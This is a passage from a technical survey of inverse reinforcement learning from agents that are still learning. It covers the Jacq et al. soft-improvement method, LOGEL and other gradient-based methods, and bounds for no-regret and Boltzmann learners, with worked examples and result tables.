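After the first improvement, the log-policy term for moving from A is −0.58. The move leads to B, where the divergence between π₁ and π₂ is 0.18. Adding half of this divergence, 0.09, gives −0.48 after rounding. With this correction, the observer recovers a reward under which the optimal chance of moving is 59%, the true optimum. The observer would otherwise conclude that the learner's current 56% chance was already optimal.

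Both columns differ from the true reward only by shaping, although neither looks much like it. Adding g(s) − γE[g(s')] with g(A) = 1.64 and g(B) = 2.32 turns the first column into the true reward. The second column requires g(A) = 1.76 and g(B) = 2.46. The shaping differs between the columns because f comes from Z(s), which depends on the values of the policy the learner is improving on. As those values rise during training, the shaping changes.

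This causes a problem when the observer combines evidence from several improvements. If the data for staying in A came from the first improvement and the data for moving came from the second, the observer would pair −0.82 with −0.53. The resulting reward would not be a shaped version of the true one.

### Fitting one reward to many improvements

In practice the observer sees trajectories rather than policies. Jacq and colleagues assume the trajectories come in K batches and the learner keeps its policy fixed within each batch. Their algorithm has four stages.

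The method first estimates each policy by finding the action probabilities that make the batch most likely. A small penalty keeps these estimates from becoming too deterministic. Without it, an action that happened not to occur in the batch could get a probability near zero, whose logarithm would be a huge negative reward.

The second stage estimates the divergences. For the actions the learner took in batch k, a separate model predicts the difference ln π_k(a|s) − ln π_{k+1}(a|s) from the state alone. The best prediction is the average of this difference over the actions, which is the divergence. Jacq and colleagues found that separate networks for the policies and the divergences gave less noisy results and better rewards.

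The two estimates give a target for every recorded transition,

y_k(s, a, s') = τ ln π_{k+1}(a|s) + τγ KL(π_k‖π_{k+1})(s').

The last stage fits a single reward function r̂ to all the targets, together with a separate function g_k for each improvement, by minimising

Σ_k Σ (y_k(s, a, s') − r̂(s, a) − g_k(s) + γg_k(s'))².

The inner sum in this consistency loss covers the transitions in batch k. Each g_k absorbs the shaping specific to its own improvement, so r̂ has to account for what all the improvements have in common. The loss does not identify the true reward, because r̂ can still contain any shaping that the functions g_k cancel.

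On larger problems, minimising this loss from a random starting point gave rewards that failed in states the observer had not seen. The algorithm therefore initialises r̂ by imitation in a third stage, before the final fit. It trains a policy to reproduce the last batch and uses the logarithm of that policy as the initial reward. If the learner had finished training by then, this initial reward would already be correct up to scale and shaping. The final stage adjusts it to fit the earlier improvements as well.

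All of this depends on good policy estimates. *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method to several agents learning at once and bounds the error in the recovered reward. If the observer uses that reward to predict the learner's next policy, and every predicted log probability is within δ of the actual one, then the recovered reward is within δτ(1 + γ) of some shaped version of the true reward. With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.96, errors of up to 0.1 in the log probabilities allow an error of about 0.06 in the reward. The observer can therefore test a recovered reward by comparing the predicted policy with the learner's next one. But the log probabilities must be accurate for every action, including rare ones. Mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.02 changes its logarithm by 0.69, which raises the allowed error in the reward to 0.41.

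The batches may also be a problem, because many learners change their policy after every episode or even every action. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimated one policy from each group of 15 consecutive episodes, assuming that the learner changes little in that time. A larger group reduces sampling error but mixes policies that differ more, so the best size depends on how fast the learner changes.

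### Results in a grid world

Jacq and colleagues first tested the theorem in a small deterministic grid world with γ = 0.96 and τ = 0.3. Most squares give a reward of −1, and the goal in one corner gives 10. The agent should avoid the middle square because of where it leads, even though its reward is no worse than its neighbours'. The grid therefore tests whether the observer can separate a square's own reward from its consequences.

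The observer received two exact policies, a uniformly random policy π₁ and its soft improvement π₂. Their scores, measured as expected return including entropy bonuses, were −19.7 and 0.72. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score, so its regret (the shortfall from that maximum) was zero up to rounding error. The state-only version also had practically zero regret and reproduced the true reward up to a small constant. The observer therefore found the optimal policy from a random policy and a mediocre one, as the theorem predicts.

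In a second experiment, the observer had to estimate the policies from 1,000 state–action pairs per update. It always assumed soft policy improvement with a temperature of τ = 0.7, although the true temperature was 0.3 and three of the four learners used other rules. Soft value iteration updates the action values directly instead of fully evaluating each policy. Q-learning adjusts its value estimates from individual experiences. Jacq and colleagues generated the "random improvements" by interpolating between the uniform policy and the optimal one, without using a learning algorithm. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

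| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Observed improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer beat three of the four learners but never reached the maximum of 5.68. Jacq and colleagues concluded that the method is "rather agnostic" to the learner's algorithm, which is a generous reading of four cases. The random improvements are an easy departure from the model because every policy in the series is partly a copy of the optimal one. With Q-learning, the observer did slightly worse than the learner despite having the most data, although the difference of 0.34 is well within the variation between runs.

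The wrong temperature is unlikely to be the main cause. Both terms of the theorem are proportional to τ, so assuming τ = 0.7 instead of 0.3 only multiplies the recovered reward by 7/3. An observer that also trains at 0.7 still ends up with the right policy. Training at 0.3 would make the observer behave too deterministically, but this would affect the results for all four learners.

A more likely explanation is that Q-learning changes its policy gradually, whereas the theorem assumes that each change is a complete soft improvement. If a learner's policy has hardly changed, the divergence is close to zero and the formula returns a reward under which the current policy is optimal, so the method cannot distinguish a slow learner from one that has finished learning. In the two-state example, if a slow learner still chose almost at random after its first update, the formula would give about −0.69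 for every action, and the observer would conclude that the learner had no preference between them.

### Results on simulated robots

Jacq and colleagues then tested the method on four simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that moves to a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Ant, which has four legs; and Hopper, which has one. The learner trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO suits the method because it collects each batch of experience with a fixed, stochastic policy. The learner gathered 32 batches in parallel for each update, and the observer saw one of them, which contained 2,048 state–action pairs.

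The observer started from a copy of the learner's last observed policy and trained on the recovered reward for 30 PPO updates, or about two million steps. Jacq and colleagues then scored the observer with the true reward, on a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1.

| Robot | Learner's updates shown to the observer | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
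| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

On three robots, the observer improved on the learner. A score of 1.54 means the observer's total gain was 54% larger than the learner's gain over the observed period, not that its return was 54% higher. The learner had also stopped training early, and with more training it might have matched or beaten the observer.

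The paper also lists scores from 0.80 to 1.15 for two methods that imitate experts. These scores are of little help in judging which approach is better, because Jacq and colleagues took them from other papers, where a score of 1 represents a nearly optimal expert and leaves little room for improvement.

### The failure on Hopper

On Hopper, training on the recovered reward made the observer worse. It began with a copy of the learner's last policy and ended up performing far below the learner's first one. Jacq and colleagues suggest that the cause is the robot's frequent falls early in training. A fall is an absorbing state, which the robot cannot leave, and they think the observer mistook it for a rewarding one. They did not test this explanation.

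Work on imitation learning suggests that the ends of episodes may be the cause. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many methods learn a reward for each step of an episode but implicitly assign zero to everything after it. An agent whose learned reward is always positive therefore tries to prolong the episode, even by going round in circles near the goal, while one whose reward is always negative tries to end it as soon as possible.

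Shaping can cause the same trouble. It is harmless over an endless run, but a run that ends in state s_T after T steps leaves a term −γ^T g(s_T) that the agent can influence. In the two-state example, all the rewards recovered from the first improvement are negative. Staying in B forever is worth 2 under the true reward but −0.32 under the recovered one. If an agent in B could end the episode and receive nothing more, the recovered reward would therefore favor quitting, although the agent should stay. A robot that can end the episode by falling over might learn to fall for the same reason. This is only a possible mechanism, because for continuous movements the log-policy term can also be positive.

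Kostrikov and colleagues proposed treating the absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode, as an ordinary state with its own learned reward. Their imitation method scored 0.99 on Hopper in the comparison above. Jacq and colleagues suggested handling absorbing states as a way to improve their own algorithm.

### What a high return shows

Jacq and colleagues judged a recovered reward by training an agent on it and measuring the agent's return under the true reward. This test is sensible if the observer only wants to perform the task. It also ignores shaping, which would make a direct comparison with the true reward misleading. A high score shows that training on the recovered reward produces behaviour that also does well under the true reward, in the environment where the learner trained.

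An agent trained on the recovered reward visits only part of the environment, so a high score does not show that the recovered reward matches the true one elsewhere. A crude reward may also be enough for a high score. Kostrikov and colleagues note that when the true reward includes a survival bonus, an agent can often solve the task with any strictly positive reward, so its success is weak evidence that the reward is right.

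Another reason the scores in the robot experiments are hard to interpret is that the observer's starting policy and reward both came from imitating the learner's last batch. Jacq and colleagues did not report how well the observer would have done with that initial reward alone, so it is unclear how much the earlier improvements contributed. The grid-world test with exact policies is better evidence for the theorem because it involved no imitation and allowed a direct comparison of the state-only reward with the true one.

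### Later tests

Ramponi and colleagues reran the algorithm in 2020 as a baseline for their own method, which assumes that the learner follows the gradient of its return. In a different grid world, the 2019 algorithm failed to recover the reward weights of a learner that used gradient steps. It recovered the weights of learners that used Q-learning and soft value iteration, but needed more observations than the newer method. These results suggest that the 2019 algorithm tolerates some, but not all, departures from soft policy improvement.

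They also repeated the Reacher and Hopper experiments with nearly the same settings, but used 16 parallel batches instead of 32 and updates 10 to 20 for both robots. The 2019 algorithm failed on Hopper again. Two other methods recovered useful rewards from the same stage of training, so the learner's early falls had not made the data useless. One was the gradient-based method, whose reward could depend only on the distance moved and the effort used, so it could not directly reward lying on the ground. The other was T-REX, which had no such restriction and trains a neural network to give later trajectories a higher total reward than earlier ones. But T-REX failed on Reacher, where the gradient-based method succeeded. The rerun did not include HalfCheetah or Ant.

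## Recovering reward weights from gradient steps

The gradient-based method in those comparisons is LOGEL ("Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner"), which Ramponi and colleagues designed for learners that improve in small steps. Soft policy improvement replaces the whole policy at once, whereas many common algorithms adjust a policy's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. A step that is too large or based on noisy data can lower the return. LOGEL allows for such steps because it assumes only that the learner follows the gradient, not that each policy is better than the last.

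### From parameter changes to weights

Let θ be the list of parameters of the learner's policy, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. LOGEL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the expected return is w·ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) are the policy's feature expectations. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the discounted total of that feature changes as that parameter increases. The gradient of the return is therefore Jw, and a learner with learning rate η_t moves from θ_t to

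θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t J_t w.

An observer who knows the parameters, learning rates and Jacobians knows everything in this equation except w. Writing Δ_t for the parameter change θ_{t+1} − θ_t, the observer looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_t ‖Δ_t − η_t J_t w‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

ŵ = (Σ_t η_t² J_tᵀJ_t)⁻¹ Σ_t η_t J_tᵀΔ_t.

The inverse exists if the matrix in brackets has full rank, which means that no combination of features has a zero gradient at every observed policy. A single step can meet this condition, and several steps can meet it together even if none does alone.

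The condition fails if some combination of the features amounts to potential shaping. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the gradient and can't be inferred from parameter changes. When the matrix is singular or nearly singular, Ramponi and colleagues add a small penalty on the length of w. The penalty makes the solution unique, but only because the observer has chosen to prefer short weight vectors.

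### The three-action example

The learner in the three-action example now has a softmax policy, in which each action has a parameter θᵢ and a probability proportional to exp(θᵢ). Raising an action's parameter changes the expected features at a rate equal to the action's probability times the difference between its features and the current expected features. If all parameters start at zero, each action has probability 1/3 and the expected features are (1/3, 1/3). The table shows the Jacobian at this policy and the step that a learner with w = (2, 1) and η = 0.3 takes.

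| Parameter | Slope of feature 1 | Slope of feature 2 | Gradient | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 2/9 | −1/9 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| θ₂ | −1/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₃ | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/3 | −0.1 |

An observer who sees the changes and knows the slopes has three equations for the two weights:

0.3(2w₁ − w₂)/9 = 0.1

0.3(−w₁ + 2w₂)/9 = 0

0.3(−w₁ − w₂)/9 = −0.1.

The second equation gives w₁ = 2w₂, the first then gives w = (2, 1), and the third is consistent with this. The learner's action probabilities have hardly changed and are now 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. An observer who mistook it for a Boltzmann expert with τ = 1 would infer weights of only (0.2, 0.1).

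If the observer wrongly assumes that η = 0.6, it infers weights half as large, (1, 0.5). These weights still explain the change perfectly, so the observer cannot detect the mistake.

### Learning rate and weight length

The same problem arises in general because the objective contains η_t and w only as a product. Multiplying every learning rate by a positive number c and dividing w by c leaves every term unchanged. If the learning rates and w are both unknown, the observer can recover the direction of w and the ratios between the learning rates at different steps, but no number of steps will reveal the length of w. A learner with strong preferences and a low learning rate looks the same as one with weak preferences and a high learning rate. In the Boltzmann model, the observer could likewise determine only w/τ. The sign of w can still be determined because learning rates must be positive.

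When the learning rates are unknown, LOGEL alternates between two calculations. It solves for w with the learning rates held fixed, and then sets each learning rate to

η_t = (J_t w)·Δ_t / ‖J_t w‖²,

or to a small positive minimum if this is lower. In the three-action example, a starting guess of η = 0.6 gives w = (1, 0.5). The gradient for these weights is (1/6, 0, −1/6), and the formula returns η = 0.6 again. The algorithm stops at once, with weights that point in the right direction but have half the right length. Ramponi and colleagues accordingly normalise both the true and the recovered weights before comparing them. Which norm to use is a separate question.

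### Estimating the policies from behaviour

An observer usually sees a learner's actions but not its parameters. Searching directly for the initial parameters, learning rates and reward weights w that make all the recorded actions most likely would require derivatives of the return of order up to the number of steps, because each policy depends on w through every earlier step. LOGEL therefore works in two stages.

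The first stage clones each policy by finding the parameters that make its own batch of actions most likely. The differences between successive clones serve as the Δ_t. The second stage finds the weights and learning rates by alternation. It needs the Jacobians, which the observer estimates from the same trajectories with the formula

J = E[Σ_t γᵗ (Σ_{l≤t} ∇ ln π(a_l|s_l)) φ(s_t, a_t)ᵀ].

Each feature the learner collects counts towards all the actions that came before it. The observer has to know how the learner's parameters determine its policy, because the direction of a gradient step depends on this, but doesn't have to know the environment's transition probabilities.

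Cloning needs a lot of data when the steps are small. In the three-action example with η = 0.3, the least-squares solution for the first weight is w₁ = 10(Δ₁ − Δ₃), which multiplies errors in the cloned parameters by ten. With 10,000 choices from each of the two policies, the standard error of w₁ is about 0.35. An observer of a Boltzmann expert reached that precision with 100 choices.

Different parameters can also produce the same policy. For example, adding the same number to all three softmax parameters leaves the policy unchanged. This does not affect LOGEL, because the least-squares solution ignores such a shift. The problem is more serious for neural networks, where very different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and the difference between two separately trained clones may have little to do with the learner's step. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*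 (2026) uses a form of cloning that may reduce this problem. A copy starts from the learner's own initial policy and takes one maximum-likelihood step on each saved batch, in chronological order. However, the method aims to reproduce the learner's performance without using rewards, and a copy could do that without matching the individual parameter changes that LOGEL needs.

### How errors affect the weights

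Ramponi and colleagues bound the error in the weights for an observer who knows the policy parameters but estimates the Jacobians from n trajectories per policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error after m learning steps is with high probability at most about

(M/c) √(dq/n) (1/√m + √(dq)),

where d is the number of policy parameters and q the number of features. M limits the size of the Jacobians, and c is larger when they distinguish the features better. More steps shrink the term 1/√m, but the term √(dq) remains. Only more accurate gradient estimates, which require more trajectories from each policy, reduce both.

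The remaining error is a bias that comes from squaring noisy estimates. Suppose there is one feature, the true slopes have an average square of s², and the observer's estimates contain independent noise with variance v. The noise averages out of the sum of J_tΔ_t but not out of the sum of J_t², so with many steps the estimate approaches

w · s²/(s² + v).

If v is a quarter of s², the observer recovers only 80% of the true weight, no matter how many steps it sees. With several features, the weights on the noisier ones shrink more, which also changes the direction of the estimated w. The bias would disappear if the observer used the same estimator as the learner on exactly the same trajectories, because both would then make the same errors.

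Errors from cloning cancel more easily, because an overestimate of θ_t makes the change before it look too large and the change after it look too small by the same amount. If the Jacobian is similar at both steps, these errors largely offset each other.

A second bound covers one step between two cloned policies with normally distributed actions. It is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the Jacobian J, which is the smallest factor by which J scales any weight vector. This explains why steps near convergence carry little information. At an optimum inside the parameter space, the gradient Jw is zero for the true weights w, so the smallest singular value is also zero. The observer could still use the equation Jw = 0, as some methods for experts do, but w = 0 and the negative of the true weights also satisfy it.

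The same problem arises with a softmax learner well before it reaches its optimum. In the three-action example, the smallest singular value is 0.19 at the uniform policy and 0.006 once the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With η = 0.3, an error of 0.01 in the measured parameter change can shift the recovered weights by 0.17 at the first policy and by 5.3 at the second. At the second policy, the learner rarely tries a₂ or a₃, so their values have little effect on its return or its next step.

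### LOGEL in grid worlds

Ramponi and colleagues tested LOGEL in a grid world with five coloured regions, with rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The learner starts in the top left corner and returns there whenever it reaches the last region. The features indicate which region the learner is in, so there are five weights to recover.

In the first experiment, the observer knew the policy parameters of a learner that used G(PO)MDP, a standard gradient method. When the observer watched a single learning step, the error in the normalised weights fell as the number of trajectories rose from 5 to 50. With only 5 trajectories of 20 moves each, the observer could compensate by watching more learning steps, up to 10. Ramponi and colleagues saw no sign that the predicted bias was making the weights less accurate.

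The experiment is less clear as a test of the full-rank condition. The learner is always in exactly one region, so the five features add up to 1 at every move. In runs of fixed length, adding the same number to all five weights changes every policy's return equally and so does not affect the exact gradient. The true weights average −0.4, so even an observer who arbitrarily set their average to zero would come close to the right direction.

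The second experiment required cloning and compared LOGEL with the 2019 algorithm on four kinds of learner. LOGEL recovered useful weights for all of them, including Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration, which do not take gradient steps. The 2019 algorithm did less well on three of the four. Ramponi and colleagues give these results only as curves, averaged over 20 runs, so the size of LOGEL's advantage is hard to judge.

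### Robots and a driving simulator

In the Reacher and Hopper tests, the observer ignored the learner's earliest updates because they were too noisy. It trained on the recovered reward with PPO, starting from the learner's initial policy. LOGEL's reward worked for both robots, although training on Reacher was slower than with the true reward.

The comparison with the 2019 algorithm favours LOGEL because LOGEL had less to learn. The 2019 algorithm fitted a neural network. For Hopper, LOGEL had only two features, so apart from the length of w, it had to find only their relative weight. For Reacher, it used a grid of 26 functions of the distance to the target, plus the squared size of the action. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called the assumption of a linear reward one of the paper's biggest weaknesses. Another reviewer wanted Ramponi and colleagues to show that LOGEL works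 on data from human learners, which they had not done.

Another test used a simulated car that has to turn onto a busier road. The learner adjusted a set of driving rules by trying random changes to their parameters, and the observer approximated these rules with a linear policy. After ten updates, Ramponi and colleagues obtained the following normalised weights.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
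|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

The paper calls the true and recovered weights "quite similar", and the angle between them is less than three degrees. But when one weight is much larger than the others, a small error in direction can mean large errors in the trade-offs. If the weights are costs, a crash is as bad as nearly 600 time steps under the true reward but only about 24 under the recovered one. A car trained on the recovered weights could therefore take far greater risks to save time.

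### A neural-network reward with a known learning rate

Sivakumar and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing features, so they replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that estimates the reward for each state. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic gradient method, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. In the form they give, the learner changes its parameters after each action by

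ηγᵗ r(s_{t+1}) ∇ ln π(a_t|s_t).

The observer clones one policy from each group of consecutive episodes, starting each clone from the previous one. It then trains the reward network so that the estimated reward, multiplied by the discount and the policy gradient, matches the difference between successive clones. It uses only the last layer of each cloned network to reduce the problem of non-unique parameters.

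This update credits each action only with the reward that immediately follows it, whereas standard REINFORCE also counts all later rewards. For a standard learner, the same calculation would give something closer to an action value than a reward. The printed training objective omits the learning rate, so the network's estimate would include η as a factor. Knowing η should in principle determine the reward's scale, but Sivakumar and colleagues rescale the recovered reward before comparing it with the true one, so their experiments do not test this.

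They also bound the average squared error of a cloned policy, measured by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. For groups of B episodes with T actions each, the bound is

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where ε is the largest change in the policy from one episode to the next, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. Larger groups reduce the middle term and increase the other two. In the experiments, γ was 0.999 and B was 15, which makes the first term about 56,000ε. Since the squared error cannot exceed 1 anyway, the bound is informative only if the policy changes by less than about 0.00002 per episode.

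The experiments used a grid of 49 squares with a reward of 20 at the goal and between −5 and −2 elsewhere. The learner trained for 5,000 episodes of 15 moves. Its policy network had two layers and 16 hidden units. Sivakumar and colleagues trained a new policy on each recovered reward and measured that policy's average true reward.

| Reward used for training | Structure of the cloned network | Average true reward |
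|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | 57.5 ± 4.2 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 16 units | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 8 units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 24 units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| Recovered | 2 layers, 32 units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| Recovered | 3 layers, 16 units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| Recovered | 5 layers, 16 units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

With the right network structure, the recovered reward worked as well as the true one. The wrong structure sometimes did no harm and sometimes lowered the score considerably, with no obvious pattern. The first 750 episodes were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward. Estimates for squares that the learner rarely visited varied most between training runs.

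It remains unclear whether this method is better than LOGEL, because Sivakumar and colleagues did not run LOGEL. They state that LOGEL's published experiments assume known policy parameters, but only the first grid-world experiment does.

### Momentum, adaptive optimisers and clipping

Both methods assume plain gradient steps, but modern learners often modify the gradient before applying it. The observer can easily correct for some of these changes, but others destroy the information the observer needs.

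Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous parameter change to each new step, so Δ_t = μΔ_{t−1} + ηJ_t w. An observer who knows μ can subtract μΔ_{t−1} and proceed as before. If the learner in the three-action example has μ = 0.9 and the observer overlooks the momentum, the second step gives weights of about (3.8, 2.0), which are almost twice as long as the true weights but point in nearly the right direction. Most of this error would go into LOGEL's estimate of the learning rate for that step. The error in direction can be larger if the gradient turns sharply between steps.

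Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by the full learning rate. If w₁ is 2 in the three-action example, the uniform learner's first step is (η, −η, −η) for any w₂ between −2 and 1, and LOGEL would always estimate w₂ as zero. Knowing the learning rate does not reveal the length of w either, because doubling all the rewards has almost no effect on Adam's steps.

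In this example, an observer who sees the actual parameters could notice that the learner is not taking plain gradient steps, since those always add up to zero for softmax parameters. This check would not work for an observer who clones the policies, because the clones do not reveal a shift common to all the parameters. Later steps contain more information about the relative sizes of gradients. An observer who knew Adam's settings could simulate the optimiser for candidate weights and compare the results with the learner's steps, but the simple least-squares solution would no longer apply.

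Clipping a gradient to a maximum length preserves its direction. In the first step of the three-action example, the gradient has length 0.47. If the learner clipped it to 0.25, an observer who knows that η = 0.3 would infer weights of about (1.06, 0.53). LOGEL would still find the right direction because it fits a separate learning rate for each step, so treating the learning rate as unknown is safer here. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately can also change the direction.

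PPO makes several passes over the same batch and clips its objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved beyond a set range. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that this violates LOGEL's assumption. LOGEL's success on Reacher and Hopper suggests that it can work despite the violation, but Hopper had only one ratio to find, so even a poor model of the learner might have been good enough there. Neither paper isolates the effects of momentum, adaptive scaling or clipping.

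### Recovering the return without features

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) also assumes gradient steps, but it treats the learner's expected return as an unknown function R(θ) of the learner's parameters instead of using features or a reward network. The observer sees noisy gradients of R at the points the learner visits and uses them to drive its own random walk through the parameter space. The walk spends time near each point in proportion to exp(R(θ)/τ), where the observer chooses the temperature τ. The logarithm of how often the walk visits each point therefore gives R up to scale and an added constant.

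The observer's walk needs gradients at points the learner may never have visited. The 2020 method weights nearby gradients more heavily, which works poorly where observations are sparse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the same approach, including a variant for high-dimensional data, and illustrates it on problems such as logistic regression. In *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026) rewrite the gradient at the desired point as a ratio of two averages over the learner's random paths. Paths that never pass through the point can then contribute, and the error falls with the square root of the number of paths. But the observer must see second derivatives as well as gradients, and the learner must add noise to its steps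 and regularly restart from random parameters.

These methods still confound the scale of the reward with the learning rate. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) obtains each gradient by dividing the parameter change by the step size, so an observer who assumes twice the true step size recovers gradients half as large. Like LOGEL, these methods model plain gradient steps, without Adam, momentum or clipping. They also recover R(θ), which measures how good each policy is, rather than the rewards of individual states and actions. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(θ) equals w·ψ(θ), and the observer could fit the weights w to the recovered values. Otherwise, the observer cannot apply the result to an environment where the same policy would have different consequences.

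## What can be inferred when the learning rule is unknown

Inverting a soft policy improvement or a gradient step works only if the observer knows how the learner updates its policy. An observer of a person, or of an agent someone else trained, may know only that the learner gets better with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how much an observer can still guarantee in that case.

### Two models of the learner

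The simplest setting has one state. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses an action a_t and receives the reward R\*(a_t), where R\* is the true reward function. The observer sees only the actions, and before each round it produces an estimate R_t of R\* from the actions so far.

The weaker of their two models requires only low regret. The learner's regret is its total shortfall from always taking the best action:

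Reg(T) = Σ_t (max_a R\*(a) − R\*(a_t)).

A no-regret learner keeps this sum below some f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so its average shortfall goes to zero. If f(T) = √T, the average is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Many learning algorithms meet this condition, which does not restrict how the learner divides its mistakes among the inferior actions.

In the other model, the learner follows a Boltzmann policy over its current reward estimates R̂_t, with a fixed temperature τ that the observer knows. The estimates must approach the truth quickly enough that

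Σ_t max_a |R̂_t(a) − R\*(a)| ≤ f(T),

where f(T) again grows more slowly than T. Such a learner never stops making mistakes. In the three-action example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, it loses about 0.42 per round even when its estimates are perfect, so it is not a no-regret learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways, each summed over all rounds:

- The best-response error is the reward that an agent would lose by taking the action that looks best under R_t.
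- The policy error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the Boltzmann policies for R_t and R\*.
- The reward error is the largest difference between R_t(a) and R\*(a) for any action.

The observer succeeds if its total error over T rounds grows more slowly than T, because its average error then approaches zero. An observer that needs only one final estimate can pick one of its T estimates at random, and its expected error is the average error over the rounds.

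### Copying the learner

Against a no-regret learner, the observer can keep the best-response error low by estimating a reward of 1 for the learner's last action and 0 for all others. The estimated best action is then always the one the learner has just taken.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the first round the observer has nothing to copy and loses at most 1. In rounds 2 to T it copies what the learner did in rounds 1 to T − 1, and the learner's total shortfall in those rounds is at most f(T). The best-response error is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

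Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for several states, |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states and the observer copies the learner's last action in each. This bound can fail if a wrong guess is irreversible. Suppose the first move leads permanently to either a region that gives a reward of 1 per round or one that gives no reward. A learner that happens to choose correctly has no regret. An observer that guesses wrongly on the first move misses a reward of 1 in every later round, because its error is measured by running its own policies from the start.

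### Low regret leaves the other rewards open

Copying reveals nothing about the rewards of actions that the learner avoids. Suppose the learner in the three-action example always takes a₁. It has no regret whether the true rewards are (2, 1, 0) or (2, 2, 2). Any estimate of a₃'s reward is wrong by at least 1 in one of these cases. The learner acts the same way in both, so more observation does not help, and the total reward error grows in proportion to T.

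The same pair rules out a guarantee on the policy error. At τ = 1 the Boltzmann policy is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) for the true rewards and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for the alternative, and no single estimate can be close to both. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that an observer can in general learn no more than the best action from a no-regret learner.

This learner seems to have known the answer in advance, but Guo and colleagues describe an ordinary algorithm that causes nearly the same problem. Explore-then-commit chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then takes the action with the best average reward for the rest. With a million rounds, it explores for about 10,000. Its regret is low on every problem of this kind. However, its exploratory choices are random whatever the rewards are, and its final choice shows which action had the best average but not by how much.

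### Averaging a Boltzmann learner's choices

A Boltzmann learner gives every action some probability, so its mistakes do carry information. The estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse pools all the choices so far. If p_t(a) is the fraction of earlier rounds in which the learner chose a, the estimate is

R_t(a) = τ (ln p_t(a) − average of ln p_t over all actions) + c.

The constant c is the average of the true rewards, and the observer has to know it or fix it by convention. Apart from this offset, the log-ratio calculation is the same one that recovers the weights of a Boltzmann expert.

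The estimate has two sources of error. One is chance. With k actions, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that every observed frequency stays within

√(2 ln(2k(T − 1)/ε)/(t − 1))

of the learner's average policy up to that point. The other is the learner's own ignorance, which makes its average policy differ from the Boltzmann policy for the true rewards. This difference is at most f(t − 1)/(2τ(t − 1)), because changing every reward by at most e changes a Boltzmann probability by at most e/(2τ).

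Turning errors in probabilities into errors in rewards multiplies them by up to 2τ/κ_t. Here κ_t is the smallest probability of any action, under either the observed frequencies or the true Boltzmann policy. The reward error in round t is therefore at most

(2τ/κ_t) √(2 ln(2k(T − 1)/ε)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ_t(t − 1)).

If f(T) = √T and κ_t stays well above zero, the sum over all rounds grows roughly as √T.

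As with soft policy improvement, rare actions cause the largest errors, which is why the bound contains the factor 1/κ_t. In the three-action example, a₃ has a probability of 0.09 at τ = 1, so 2τ/κ_t is about 22. At τ = 0.25, a₃ is much rarer, and 2τ/κ_t is about 1,500. After 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.05, the first term of the bound is 1.2 at τ = 1 and 80 at τ = 0.25, although the rewards range only from 0 to 2.

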